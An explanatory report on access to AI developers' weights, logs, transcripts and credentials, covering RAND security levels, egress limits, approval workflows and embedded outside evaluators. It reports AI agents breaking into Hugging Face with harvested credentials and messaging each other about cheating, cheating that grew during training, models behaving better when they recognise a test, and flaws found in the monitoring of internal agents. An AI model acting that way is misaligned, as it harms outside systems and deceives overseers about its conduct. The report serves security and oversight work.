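# Who may read and copy an AI model's internal logs and system files

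## What a model's logs and system files contain and what copying them can cause

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, is stored as files on a developer's servers. The most valuable files hold the weights, which are the billions or even trillions of numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers also keep copies of the weights from earlier in training, measurements of how the training went, transcripts of what the model has written, the code that produced the model, and the passwords and keys that its servers use.

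People who look for faults in models want much of this material because a model's public behaviour often reveals little about why it does something or when it started doing it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely has enough detail for outsiders to check a developer's safety claims. They want auditors to see a model's internals (its weights, and what it computes between input and output) and how the developer trained it. They also list theft of a model or of user data among the risks an auditor should examine. Deciding who gets access is difficult because an auditor needs some of the same access a thief would want.

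### The materials

The files differ in size by a factor of more than a trillion, and size is a poor guide to harm.

| Material | What it reveals | Rough size | Research that needs it | What a copy can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Everything the model can do | Gigabytes to terabytes | Any study that opens up or retrains the model | Run the model without the developer's safeguards |
| Checkpoints (weights saved at one moment in training) | How abilities and faults developed | Up to seven times the 16-bit weights, each | Finding when a behaviour appeared | Run the model, or carry on training it |
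| Activations | What the model computed on a particular text | Kilobytes per word; petabytes for a large study | Explaining why the model gave an answer | Expose the text that went in |
| Training logs | Schedule, faults, changes of data | Megabytes to gigabytes | Tracing a fault to its cause | Give a rival parts of the recipe |
| Transcripts | What users asked and what the model replied | Kilobytes per conversation | Finding misuse and failures in real use | Expose private conversations; help a rival imitate the model |
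| Chain of thought | The reasoning text before an answer | Often longer than the answer | Looking for cheating or deception | The same as transcripts |
| System prompts | The developer's standing instructions to the model | Kilobytes | Separating a product's rules from the model's own habits | Show an attacker which rules to get around |
| Code and configuration | The developer's methods | Megabytes | Reproducing a result | Improve a rival's later models |
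| Stored credentials | Nothing about the model | Often under a kilobyte | None, beyond operating the systems | Open other systems |

The space a model's weights take depends on how many bytes the developer uses to store each number. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual figures as two bytes per parameter for the 16-bit weights that the model computes with, and 14 bytes per parameter for a full training snapshot, which also includes a more precise copy of every weight and two running statistics about it. For a 13-billion-parameter model, *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) reports about 25 gigabytes of weights and 148 gigabytes of this extra state, spread over 204 files. Moonshot AI released its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026 as a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), which is little more than half a byte per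 parameter. A snapshot of a model that size at 14 bytes per parameter would be about 25 times larger.

A thief who only wants to use a model needs the small file, while a researcher studying how the model developed needs a series of checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sampled about 20 checkpoints from each of several models to find the order in which skills emerge. The models all came from developers who publish their checkpoints, and none had more than 13 billion parameters. To repeat the study on a leading commercial model, a researcher would have to ask the company for access to its checkpoints.

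Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes a text. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) recorded them to train sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into features a person may be able to recognise. At a single recording point in a 9-billion-parameter model, the activations for 8 billion tokens (fragments of words) filled about 100 tebibytes, thousands of times the size of the model, and the whole project saved about 20 pebibytes. Its successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), stored about 110 petabytes. A person could not carry 110 petabytes out of a building. But the 100 tebibytes from the first project works out to roughly 14 kilobytes a token, so one recording point's activations for a thousand-token conversation take up only about 14 megabytes.

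Training logs are small by comparison but reveal more than one might expect. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an openly documented model, describes continuous monitoring of prediction error (the "loss"), numerical stability, hardware and speed. After one restart, the log showed that each chip had slowed from 585 to 554 trillion operations a second, and the team fixed the cause. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the loss curve visibly shifts wherever the developers changed the mix of training data, so a rival with only that curve would learn when the mix changed but not what it contained. The Mellum2 team also traced two early spikes in the loss to bad data, such as a passage consisting of a single repeated token. *TokenSmith* (2025) is a tool that helps with this work by retrieving the batch of text used at the step where the loss jumped, so it is useful only to someone who has both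 the log and the data.

Chain of thought can also show when a problem developed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that after the company's models broke into outside systems in July 2026, it reviewed the reasoning and actions recorded during training and found that complex cheating had become more common during one run.

### Four kinds of harm

Someone who copies the weights gets a working model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, and by the time Willison wrote about the model, seven providers were offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter. Stolen weights would run just as well, and a thief would pay to run the model but not to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), compares the reported $78 million cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 with a running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The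 thief would also escape any monitoring and restrictions the developer had placed around the model.

The benefits of copied methods come more slowly and last longer. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a stolen training technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided they have the computing power, data and engineers to use it, but does not give them a model to run. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had learned of it before publication could have made each later model more useful. Some methods take tens of thousands of lines of code, but others can be explained in a few sentences of conversation, so securing the code repository protects only some of them. Transcripts and chains of thought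 can also leak methods and abilities if someone has enough of them. A rival can train its own model to imitate them, a practice called distillation, which RAND counts among the ways of taking a model.

Copied credentials can do damage in other systems. According to OpenAI's account of the July intrusion, the agents got in using publicly exposed user credentials, then gathered database, cloud and code-repository credentials from the servers they reached. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials. Passwords and keys sometimes end up in configuration files and logs by accident, so a researcher who asks for "the logs" may receive a key that nobody meant to share.

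Transcripts can expose users' conversations, and so, less obviously, can activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different inputs to a transformer, the standard design for language models, produce different activations. They ran billions of tests on six models without finding two inputs that produced the same activations, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact input text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes some limits. The proof depends on certain conditions, which the older model GPT-2 meets, and the paper's version of the problem assumes one set of numbers for every position in the text. Exactly one text then fits, but finding it efficiently is hard. It seems safest to treat activations recorded from users' conversations as copies of those conversations. Activations recorded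 on other text, such as the training-like text that Lieberum and colleagues used, do not carry this risk.

Copying and careless storage can also spoil a record as evidence, because an investigator has to know where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it since. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that one of its training runs was no longer retrievable from the logging service and that the local file that should have held the same data was missing. Only 74 measurements from after step 19,000 survived, scattered through fragments of logs. The researchers keep a ledger of SHA-256 hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file, and their plotting programs check their inputs before drawing anything. A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, but not that the file was accurate or complete to begin with.

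SecurityWeek, a trade publication, notes that an intruder may want to alter a model's weights without stealing them, and that a thief can copy the weights and leave the original file unchanged. The owner would then have no missing file to reveal the theft.

### Why a running system is harder to protect

Encryption protects model weights stored on a disk, but a machine has to decrypt them into its memory to use them, and anyone with enough control over the machine may be able to read them there. The proposed remedy is confidential computing, which uses hardware to seal off a region of memory, even from the machine's administrators. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that developers should move towards it, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not yet ready for production.

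A training run also keeps changing the files that someone might want to copy. Maurya and colleagues explain that the weights and the optimiser's statistics stay fixed while the model processes a batch of data, then change in a short update step. A copy that begins before an update and finishes after it mixes two versions of the model. It would be unreliable for resuming training and worse as evidence, because it records a model that never existed. Checkpointing software therefore has to collect all the pieces as they stood at the same step, from what may be thousands of chips.

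The software also makes many copies so that training can recover from failures. Han and colleagues cite 54 days of training for Meta's Llama 3 that had 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected. Their own system stores recovery data in a machine's memory, in a neighbouring machine's memory and in remote storage to minimise the work lost in a failure. Each of these places needs protection. RAND lists less secure extra copies as a separate attack route and warns that one such copy can undo otherwise thorough security. The same risk arises when a researcher exports a file to a laptop, because the original's permissions, access log and deletion date stay on the server.

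### Opening, reading, copying and passing on

A person is allowed to read a file when someone entitled to decide has agreed to it, usually for a purpose. An account may be able to open the file without that permission, simply because nobody restricted access. Permission to read a file does not automatically include permission to copy it, nor does permission to copy it include permission to give the copy to anyone else. A researcher investigating a loss spike might be allowed to read a training log on the company's server but not to save it at home or send it to a friend at another laboratory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define acting "without authorization" to include an employee with legitimate access passing material to someone who should not have it.

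Software can enforce some of these distinctions. At the third of its five security levels, RAND expects staff to work with weights only through an interface that lets them use the model but makes the file harder to take. This is practical because most work with weights does not require the whole file, and it gives a developer some hope of enforcing a rule that permits use but forbids copying. An interface offers much less protection for a system prompt, a password or a clever training trick, because a person can remember it after reading it once. Permission to read these is nearly permission to copy them, so the developer has to rely on trust, contracts or limiting the number of readers.

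In security, an insider is someone who already has legitimate access. The term now has to cover AI agents as well as people, because an agent may work with a researcher's permissions. The standard precaution is least privilege, which gives each account only the access its current task needs. RAND includes this rule in its lowest level of protection, along with an audit trail, which records who did what to which data, when, and under whose approval. Developers can also require a second person's approval or set an egress limit, which caps how much data leaves the network. Least privilege is awkward to apply to research because someone looking for an unknown fault can't say in advance which files will show it.

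### RAND's five security levels

Much of the debate about protecting models uses a scale that RAND introduced in 2024 after interviewing 32 experts. It defines each security level (SL) by the attackers that a system at that level should be able to stop. RAND designed the levels for model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since adapted them to methods.

| Level | What the protection should achieve | The attacker RAND has in mind |
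|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stops amateurs | One person with some security experience, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Likely stops most professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort or untargeted attacks | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Likely stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources and much better access |
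| SL4 | Likely stops most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources behind them |
| SL5 | Could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with access that a state has built up over decades |

RAND's scale addresses insider threats only from SL3 upwards. A developer can fully meet SL2 and still have little protection against its own staff, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach for everyone. Companies do not publish which level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps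 starting on SL4. If so, the typical laboratory was still building its defences against insiders.

### Five views and three questions

Five views about access follow from these facts.

- Developers should give access to as few people as possible, because every additional reader is another way for the material to get out.
- Outside evaluators should have the access of an employee in the same role, because a developer that picks what they see also shapes what they find.
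- Access should cover a named task and end on a named date.
- Researchers should study how people use models without reading individual users' conversations.
- Safety staff should be free to share what they find, under rules that everyone knows beforehand.

The people who hold these views disagree about whether a developer would notice if someone with legitimate access copied a file. They also disagree about whether the limits that suit staff would suit AI agents working with a researcher's permissions, and about who decides which reading, copying and sharing is authorised.

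## The case for giving access to as few people as possible

People who favour very tight access start from the fact that a developer can withdraw someone's access to a file but cannot recall a copy that has already leaked. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, of one of the most capable models of its time leaking irreversibly. Strict rules might also do harm, by stopping someone from finding a dangerous fault in time, but a company that has been too strict with a researcher can loosen its rules the next week and usually make up for the delay in research.

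Each additional person with access adds risk, even if everyone is honest, because an attacker can steal that person's password, trick them or threaten them. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a leak in a given year, independently of everyone else. The chance of at least one leak among *n* people is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 5% for 50 people and 63% for 1,000. Careful vetting would lower the risk per person, but a company that can't tell which employees are the risky ones can still reduce the total risk by giving fewer people access.

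RAND urged developers to move all copies of a model's weights to a few monitored systems, authorise fewer people to access them, harden the interfaces that everyone else uses, and set up programmes to detect insider threats. It thought a developer could do most of this within about a year, and found in 2024 that the leading companies had not yet fully adopted these measures.

Theft is more serious for a company whose models can automate AI research, because the thief would gain the means to do that research as well as the product itself. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers this case. It is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from AI developers, government and data-centre companies. Stolen methods are valuable too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better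 methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. On that trend, a rival whose methods are a year out of date would need roughly three times the computing power to get the same performance.

### Following one researcher's request

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager, a service that controls who can use what on the company's research supercomputers. Suppose a researcher there wants two checkpoints of an unreleased model, to find out when it started cheating on tests. The request would go roughly like this.

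1. The researcher searches AccessManager for the storage that holds the checkpoints and requests a role that can open it. In 2024 the service used GPT-4 to suggest a narrow role, so that people would rely less on broad ones that open far more than they need.
2. AccessManager applies the policy for that storage. The policy determines who can approve the request and can be strict or flexible, depending on what the storage contains.
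3. Because this storage contains weights, more than one person has to agree. The approvers also have a chance to notice if GPT-4 suggested the wrong role.
4. The service grants the role. The researcher can now work with the checkpoints inside the research environment, where the network blocks all outgoing traffic except to destinations on an approved list.
5. The grant expires after a set period. Unless the researcher renews it, the account goes back to having no special privileges.

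Expiry removes old permissions that people often keep after changing projects because nobody remembers to revoke them. If a researcher needed access only in January, an attacker who takes over the account in March can't use that access. Multi-party approval stops an attacker who has one stolen account and no way to persuade the approvers. It does much less against a researcher who gives a plausible reason but has a bad motive, because the approvers can judge only the reason. They may also start approving out of habit if they see many requests.

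Thiergart and colleagues want a stronger rule for the most sensitive models, under which at least one of the two people approving an operation on the weights would have to be a specially vetted custodian. The system could enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them so that neither could act alone. The US government guidance they build on also suggests rotating the approvers, which makes it harder for two people to arrange a theft together.

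Anthropic published similar plans in October 2024. Anthropic (2026), the company's record of changes to its safety policy, still lists them: temporary access with the fewest permissions needed, a prompt on a physical security key, a stated justification and another employee's approval. The company also planned to plant fake model weights to expose anyone who opened them. It called the plans non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place.

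These limits do not stop a person from copying a file while they have access. A developer needs a separate control for that, usually a limit on what can leave the network.

### What an egress limit can protect

An egress limit makes a large theft slow. The table below illustrates this, assuming that a thief can use the whole connection without interruption at either 1 megabyte per second or a hundredth of that speed. Kimi K3 is the openly published model whose size the previous section gave.

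| Material | Size | Time at 1 megabyte per second | Time at 10 kilobytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training snapshot of a model as large as Kimi K3 | About 39 terabytes | 15 months | 124 years |
| Kimi K3's published weights | 1.56 terabytes | 18 days | 4.9 years |
| A model with 1 terabyte of weights | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| Activations from a thousand-token conversation, at one recording point | 14 megabytes | 14 seconds | 23 minutes |
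| Text from a training log | 5 megabytes | 5 seconds | 8 minutes |
| A password or key | Under 1 kilobyte | Under a thousandth of a second | Under a tenth of a second |

Rate limits protect weights far better than they protect logs. Slowing the connection a hundredfold makes stealing a terabyte take years instead of days, but someone could still copy out a log in minutes. Any limit strict enough to prevent that would also stop people from sending each other ordinary documents.

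Even for weights, a cap of 1 megabyte per second is not very safe. The attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop have several months, so they could complete an 11.6-day transfer many times over unless somebody noticed. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce a cap so strict that a thief could not finish in any realistic time, even if nobody noticed. They would keep the most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks each within a single building. Any transfer too large for the cap would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

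Thiergart and colleagues' design depends on the weights being much larger than everything that legitimately needs to leave the enclave. This is plausible for a research team, which could still receive something like 200,000 tokens of text every second under the cap of 1 megabyte per second. It is much less plausible for a popular chatbot. If 100 million people each received three kilobytes of text a day, the service would send out 300 gigabytes daily, more than three times what the cap allows. In under four days, it would send out as much data as a terabyte of weights. Thiergart and colleagues say that a developer needs other controls where the size assumption fails, and they designed their network for training and internal use, with no connection to the outside world. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers.

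For logs, transcripts and credentials, then, the developer mostly has to control who can open them in the first place.

### Labels on files and on jobs

A company with millions of files can't review each one individually, but it can label files by sensitivity and have software apply each label's rules. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce formal sensitivity labels at the third of their five levels for protecting methods. Their scheme attaches tags to files in the storage system itself, and the tags restrict what people and programs can do with the contents. For example, a tag on the log of a failed training run might let the training team read it on company machines but not export it.

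Thiergart and colleagues assign every position in the company one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how close the position brings a person to the most sensitive models and the systems that protect them. The company uses the level to decide how thoroughly to vet the person and how closely to monitor what they do.

- At SenL-1 and SenL-2, staff sign a standard confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring, which amounts to periodic criminal-record checks and reviews of their accounts.
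- SenL-3 adds a duty to report foreign contacts and limits on second jobs.
- SenL-4 adds interviews with the person and their referees, and a duty to give notice of travel.
- SenL-5 is for the custodians of the weights. They accept intensive monitoring of their work on restricted systems, as well as restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

The company would also repeat the vetting every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only SenL-5 staff could enter the secure areas without an escort, and even they could not enter alone.

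A developer needs both kinds of label. The label on a file determines which positions can open it and for what purpose, and the label on a position determines how much the company checks and records about whoever holds it. Using both, a developer could let a SenL-2 researcher read a loss curve with only an entry in the access log, while access to a checkpoint would require a custodian, a second approver and a record of every command. Anthropic's 2024 plans outline a combination of the two, with several clearance levels for staff, a classification for data and a set of permissions for each role. The plans cover training techniques and settings as well as weights.

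Labels work only if somebody applied the right one. A training log with a low-sensitivity label may contain a stray password, which many people will then be able to read. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out a related difficulty, which is that the same training recipe can exist as code, as an internal document and as something its inventors know. For this reason, they decided against assigning particular controls to particular kinds of secret. A tag can stay attached to code or a document as it moves around the network, but it can't be attached to what a person knows.

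### When the secret is in someone's head

One objection to restricting access is that the most valuable methods live in people's heads and conversations, so locking up the files might be pointless. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues largely accept the premise. They found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect, and participants in their workshop said that a stranger could have learned the attention mechanism, the idea behind today's language models, by overhearing a phone call. The participants ranked human intelligence, meaning bribery, coaxing, planted job candidates and careless talk, as the top threat. They thought that even amateurs could exploit some of the weaknesses involved, such as what former employees know.

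RAND proposes letting only a few people know the whole secret. The company divides its knowledge into compartments and controls what passes between them, so that one indiscreet or dishonest person can give away only a part. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an imaginary company where one team has found a much cheaper way to train models. Dr. Chen, who works on a different team, needs to know how the savings depend on the training data because her team is deciding which data to collect next.

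| Level of protection for methods | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What an intruder in her account could get |
|---|---|---|
| None | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can see, and she saves it to her laptop | The whole recipe |
| 1 | She logs in securely, opens the other team's files and reads the recipe | The recipe, and every other team's methods |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary of how the savings vary with the data | The summary and her own team's files |
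| 3 | The recipe now has a codeword and an owner. The owner lets a cleared colleague write the summary, and software logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between the two teams | The same as at level 2, with a risk of detection if the intruder asks several teams for material |
| 4 | Two people on the other team have to approve, and the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies her copy | The same, since the other team's files use separate encryption keys |
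| 5 | She does not know who works on the recipe. An administrator passes on her question, two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and two people hand it over on a removable drive | The same, and no network connects the two teams |

The largest gain comes at the second level, where Dr. Chen receives an answer to her question instead of the recipe. This requires no special technology, only managers who ask what a colleague needs to know. The higher levels make it harder to bypass the managers' decisions and easier to trace a leak.

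Even with compartments, the people who invent a method still remember it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that isolating methods completely is extremely difficult and perhaps infeasible. At the top level, they turn to restrictions on people's lives, with no remote work, limits on travel and possibly living quarters on site. They don't claim that every method deserves such treatment, and they leave each company to decide which ones do. Compartments therefore answer the objection only in part. They limit the damage from each leak, but they prevent leaks only by people outside the compartment.

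### The cost to safety research

Dr. Chen had a narrow question, so a summary was enough. But someone investigating a fault nobody understands may not know what to ask. The team that built the recipe would write the summary and leave out whatever it thought irrelevant. If the fault came from something the team had overlooked, the summary would probably omit it too. So compartments could make safety research worse as well as slower.

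The evidence on how much productivity strict access limits would sacrifice is mostly opinion, although some of it comes from people with no reason to exaggerate. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, was arguing for much stronger security in *Security*, her talk for FAR.AI on 30 May 2025, when she warned that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to AI companies. At RAND's workshop, some experts stressed the need for strict measures and others stressed the expense, but each group generally accepted the other's point. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense. Only one of the 20 participants specialised in AI safety and one in AI research. Most of the others worked in security, so they were better placed to judge the protection than the loss to research.

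The rules that Thiergart and colleagues propose in the SL5 draft could slow mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The draft places this work in the weight enclaves, because it needs direct access to the weights, and bans interactive coding there. Someone would have to test and cryptographically sign every program before a researcher could run it. Interpretability researchers often look at a result, change a line of code and look again, so reviewing each change could turn an afternoon's work into weeks. The draft allows freer experiments outside the enclaves, including on less sensitive models, so a researcher could develop a method there and bring in the finished program. This would help least with faults that appear only in the most capable model.

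The draft also suggests that a developer could save bandwidth by stripping the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. Safety staff who look for deception want to read that reasoning. They could do so inside, but then more people would need access to the enclave.

In 2026, according to SecurityWeek, OpenAI paused some reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run after the Hugging Face intrusion and tests suggesting that its coming Astra model might reach the "critical" level for cyber-attack ability. It also moved programs that run untrusted or model-written code into stronger isolation. These delays show that a leading company can absorb weeks of delay for security. But they came from efforts to contain models and held up training, so they don't show how much dividing access into compartments would slow the company's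 safety team.

Better tools could make restricted access less of a hindrance to research. Anthropic's plans include research software that is easy to use and gives no direct access to the weights, which should be enough for much everyday work. The case for a very short list is therefore strongest for the weights, because few people need to hold them and an egress limit can protect them. It is weaker for logs and reasoning text, because an egress limit does little to protect them and far more of the research depends on reading them.

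### How far developers have gone

Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3 (the estimate cited in the previous section), but added that some were at a much lower level. The security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic have contributed to the SL5 draft, though contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that the SL5 team is now building mock data centres with leading developers.

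RAND's SL3 covers insiders, including a senior member of the research team. Anthropic's similarly named standard, ASL-3, is narrower. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude "sophisticated" insiders from the standard. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

The change is contentious because of how the footnote defines "sophisticated." An insider is sophisticated if they have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, and basic otherwise. The definition does not mention skill, so a junior engineer who can request access is sophisticated, while a skilled hacker in sales who cannot is basic. Read literally, the ASL-3 commitment to protect against insiders applied only to those who had no such access and could not request it. It would not cover the researcher in the AccessManager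 example.

Anthropic called this a minor revision, with some justification. The standard already excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, including those that work through insiders. Anthropic's stated reason was that its models should add little to the harm such attackers could already do. The footnote also limits only what the company promised under ASL-3. Approvals, temporary grants and monitoring apply to the people it excludes, and the change did not require Anthropic to drop these controls. But a reader who took "ASL-3" to mean protection against insiders in general, as RAND's SL3 does, would have been wrong about the people with the best opportunity to steal a model.

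Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since February, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It also sets a goal of keeping central logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. For models that could largely automate AI research, the policy recommends that every leading developer show that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic's summaries of its later revisions, up to 26 May 2026, list no change on this point.

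This recommendation covers the people whom the 2025 footnote left out, but it is weaker than a promise because Anthropic says it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations on its own. It is also unusually broad because it would restrict everyone, including the chief executive, who at most companies has the final say over access. Employees who report to the chief executive would find such a rule very hard to enforce.

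## The case for giving outside evaluators an employee's access

An employee who thinks the chief executive has broken the company's safety rules may be afraid to say so in public, while an outsider has less to fear but usually sees much less. Some safety researchers therefore want developers to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company on its own systems. These evaluators would have employee-like access, meaning they could see roughly what the developer's staff in the same role can see.

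The main advocates are METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most capable AI models, and Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting models that deceive people. Staff from both contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, in which Brundage and colleagues call for auditors with deep access to non-public information. Such organisations would gain work and influence if developers agreed, so each step of their argument needs checking.

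### What tests of a finished model miss

Outside evaluators often get a model shortly before its release, give it tasks and study the answers. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one part of a company and draws a conclusion about the whole. A model can do harm even if the developer only uses it internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Evaluators who tested only OpenAI's forthcoming products would not have seen it.

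Evaluators need access to internal models, but a developer can provide it without giving them all the access an employee has. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all did this for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot in which METR used their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents, across all the major companies, in which agents acted against their developers' intentions.

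Other risks depend on what a company's staff do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an example in its account of the Hugging Face incident. On 4 July, OpenAI's agents overloaded an internal server and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations, replaced the server and approved a restart on 7 July. The next day, new agents were using the replacement to send each other messages about cheating. To judge whether OpenAI restarted too soon, an evaluator would have to read records and ask people what the staff knew and who made the decision, because no test of a model could show that.

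Evaluators also need inside access to find some flaws in a developer's defences. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, includes a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October also found some. Nobody could have found these flaws by questioning Claude or ChatGPT. These exercises support giving evaluators access to company systems, but three weeks on a named system is a defined task, so they don't settle how open-ended that access should be.

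A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports test-recognition rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with more reinforcement learning. When researchers removed this awareness, the models' covert harmful behaviour increased, and when they added it, the behaviour decreased. A clean test result might therefore mean that the model is safe or that it noticed the test. Apollo Research (2026) concludes that evaluators need deeper access, including "white-box" access to a model's internals.

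This is a good argument for showing evaluators the internals and the reasoning text, but a weaker one for having them work on site, since a developer could provide the same access through a secure connection. Evaluators also need time to use what they are given, and according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, outside groups lack both the time and the model access to test rigorously.

Apollo Research wants outsiders to review training runs as well. If a developer says that its model showed no sign of scheming during training but is unwilling to publish the records behind the claim, an independent reviewer could read them and report only the conclusion. Apollo concedes that a developer knows far more about its own training runs than any outsider could learn. But it argues that detecting scheming takes separate expertise, which one organisation could build by working with many developers if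 such reviews become normal practice.

An evaluator could do all of this with a long enough list of agreed materials, but would have to know that each file exists before requesting it, and then rely on the developer to choose the right one. Employees can search for themselves, overhear that something odd happened, and ask the colleague who was there. It is unclear how often that makes a difference.

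### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in full. The evaluators would verify that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods and finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the proposal.

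Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they promised to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". That wording is much looser than Amodei's. A company could keep this promise by paying a firm to test a finished model, without giving it access to the company's training records or offices.

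Anthropic's first partner under the new commitment was the consulting company Accenture. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic says there that embedded evaluators can observe a model's training, follow decisions about its release and talk to employees. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

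### What six METR staff got at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who have company equipment and workspace. According to a Ukrainian news report (Sizov, 2026), the team has Anthropic laptops and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The report adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

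Setting access by role also limits it. An Anthropic risk assessor presumably cannot download the weights of an unreleased model or browse the legal department's files, so METR's staff cannot either. Employee-like access is compatible with the least-privilege rules in the previous section, as long as the developer applies the same rules to employees and evaluators. These limits would be a problem for METR only if it needed files that Anthropic's own risk team could not open.

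METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic has given up any right to block them. The company can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

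Anthropic's stated principle is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company. METR's standard policy is to take no money from developers for independent assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. It can afford this because it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. Accenture, by contrast, is a large business that has entered a commercial partnership with the company it will evaluate.

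Amodei and Anthropic both compare the arrangement to banking, where regulators station supervisors inside the largest banks. Gyges, writing a month before the METR terms came out, rejects the comparison. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees; similar ties might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

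The point about authority still applies under the October terms. Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes, but METR has no legal right to stay. There is some evidence against the point about closeness, because METR had already criticised Anthropic in public (as described below). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, also says in the EconoTimes article that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

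### METR's investigation at OpenAI

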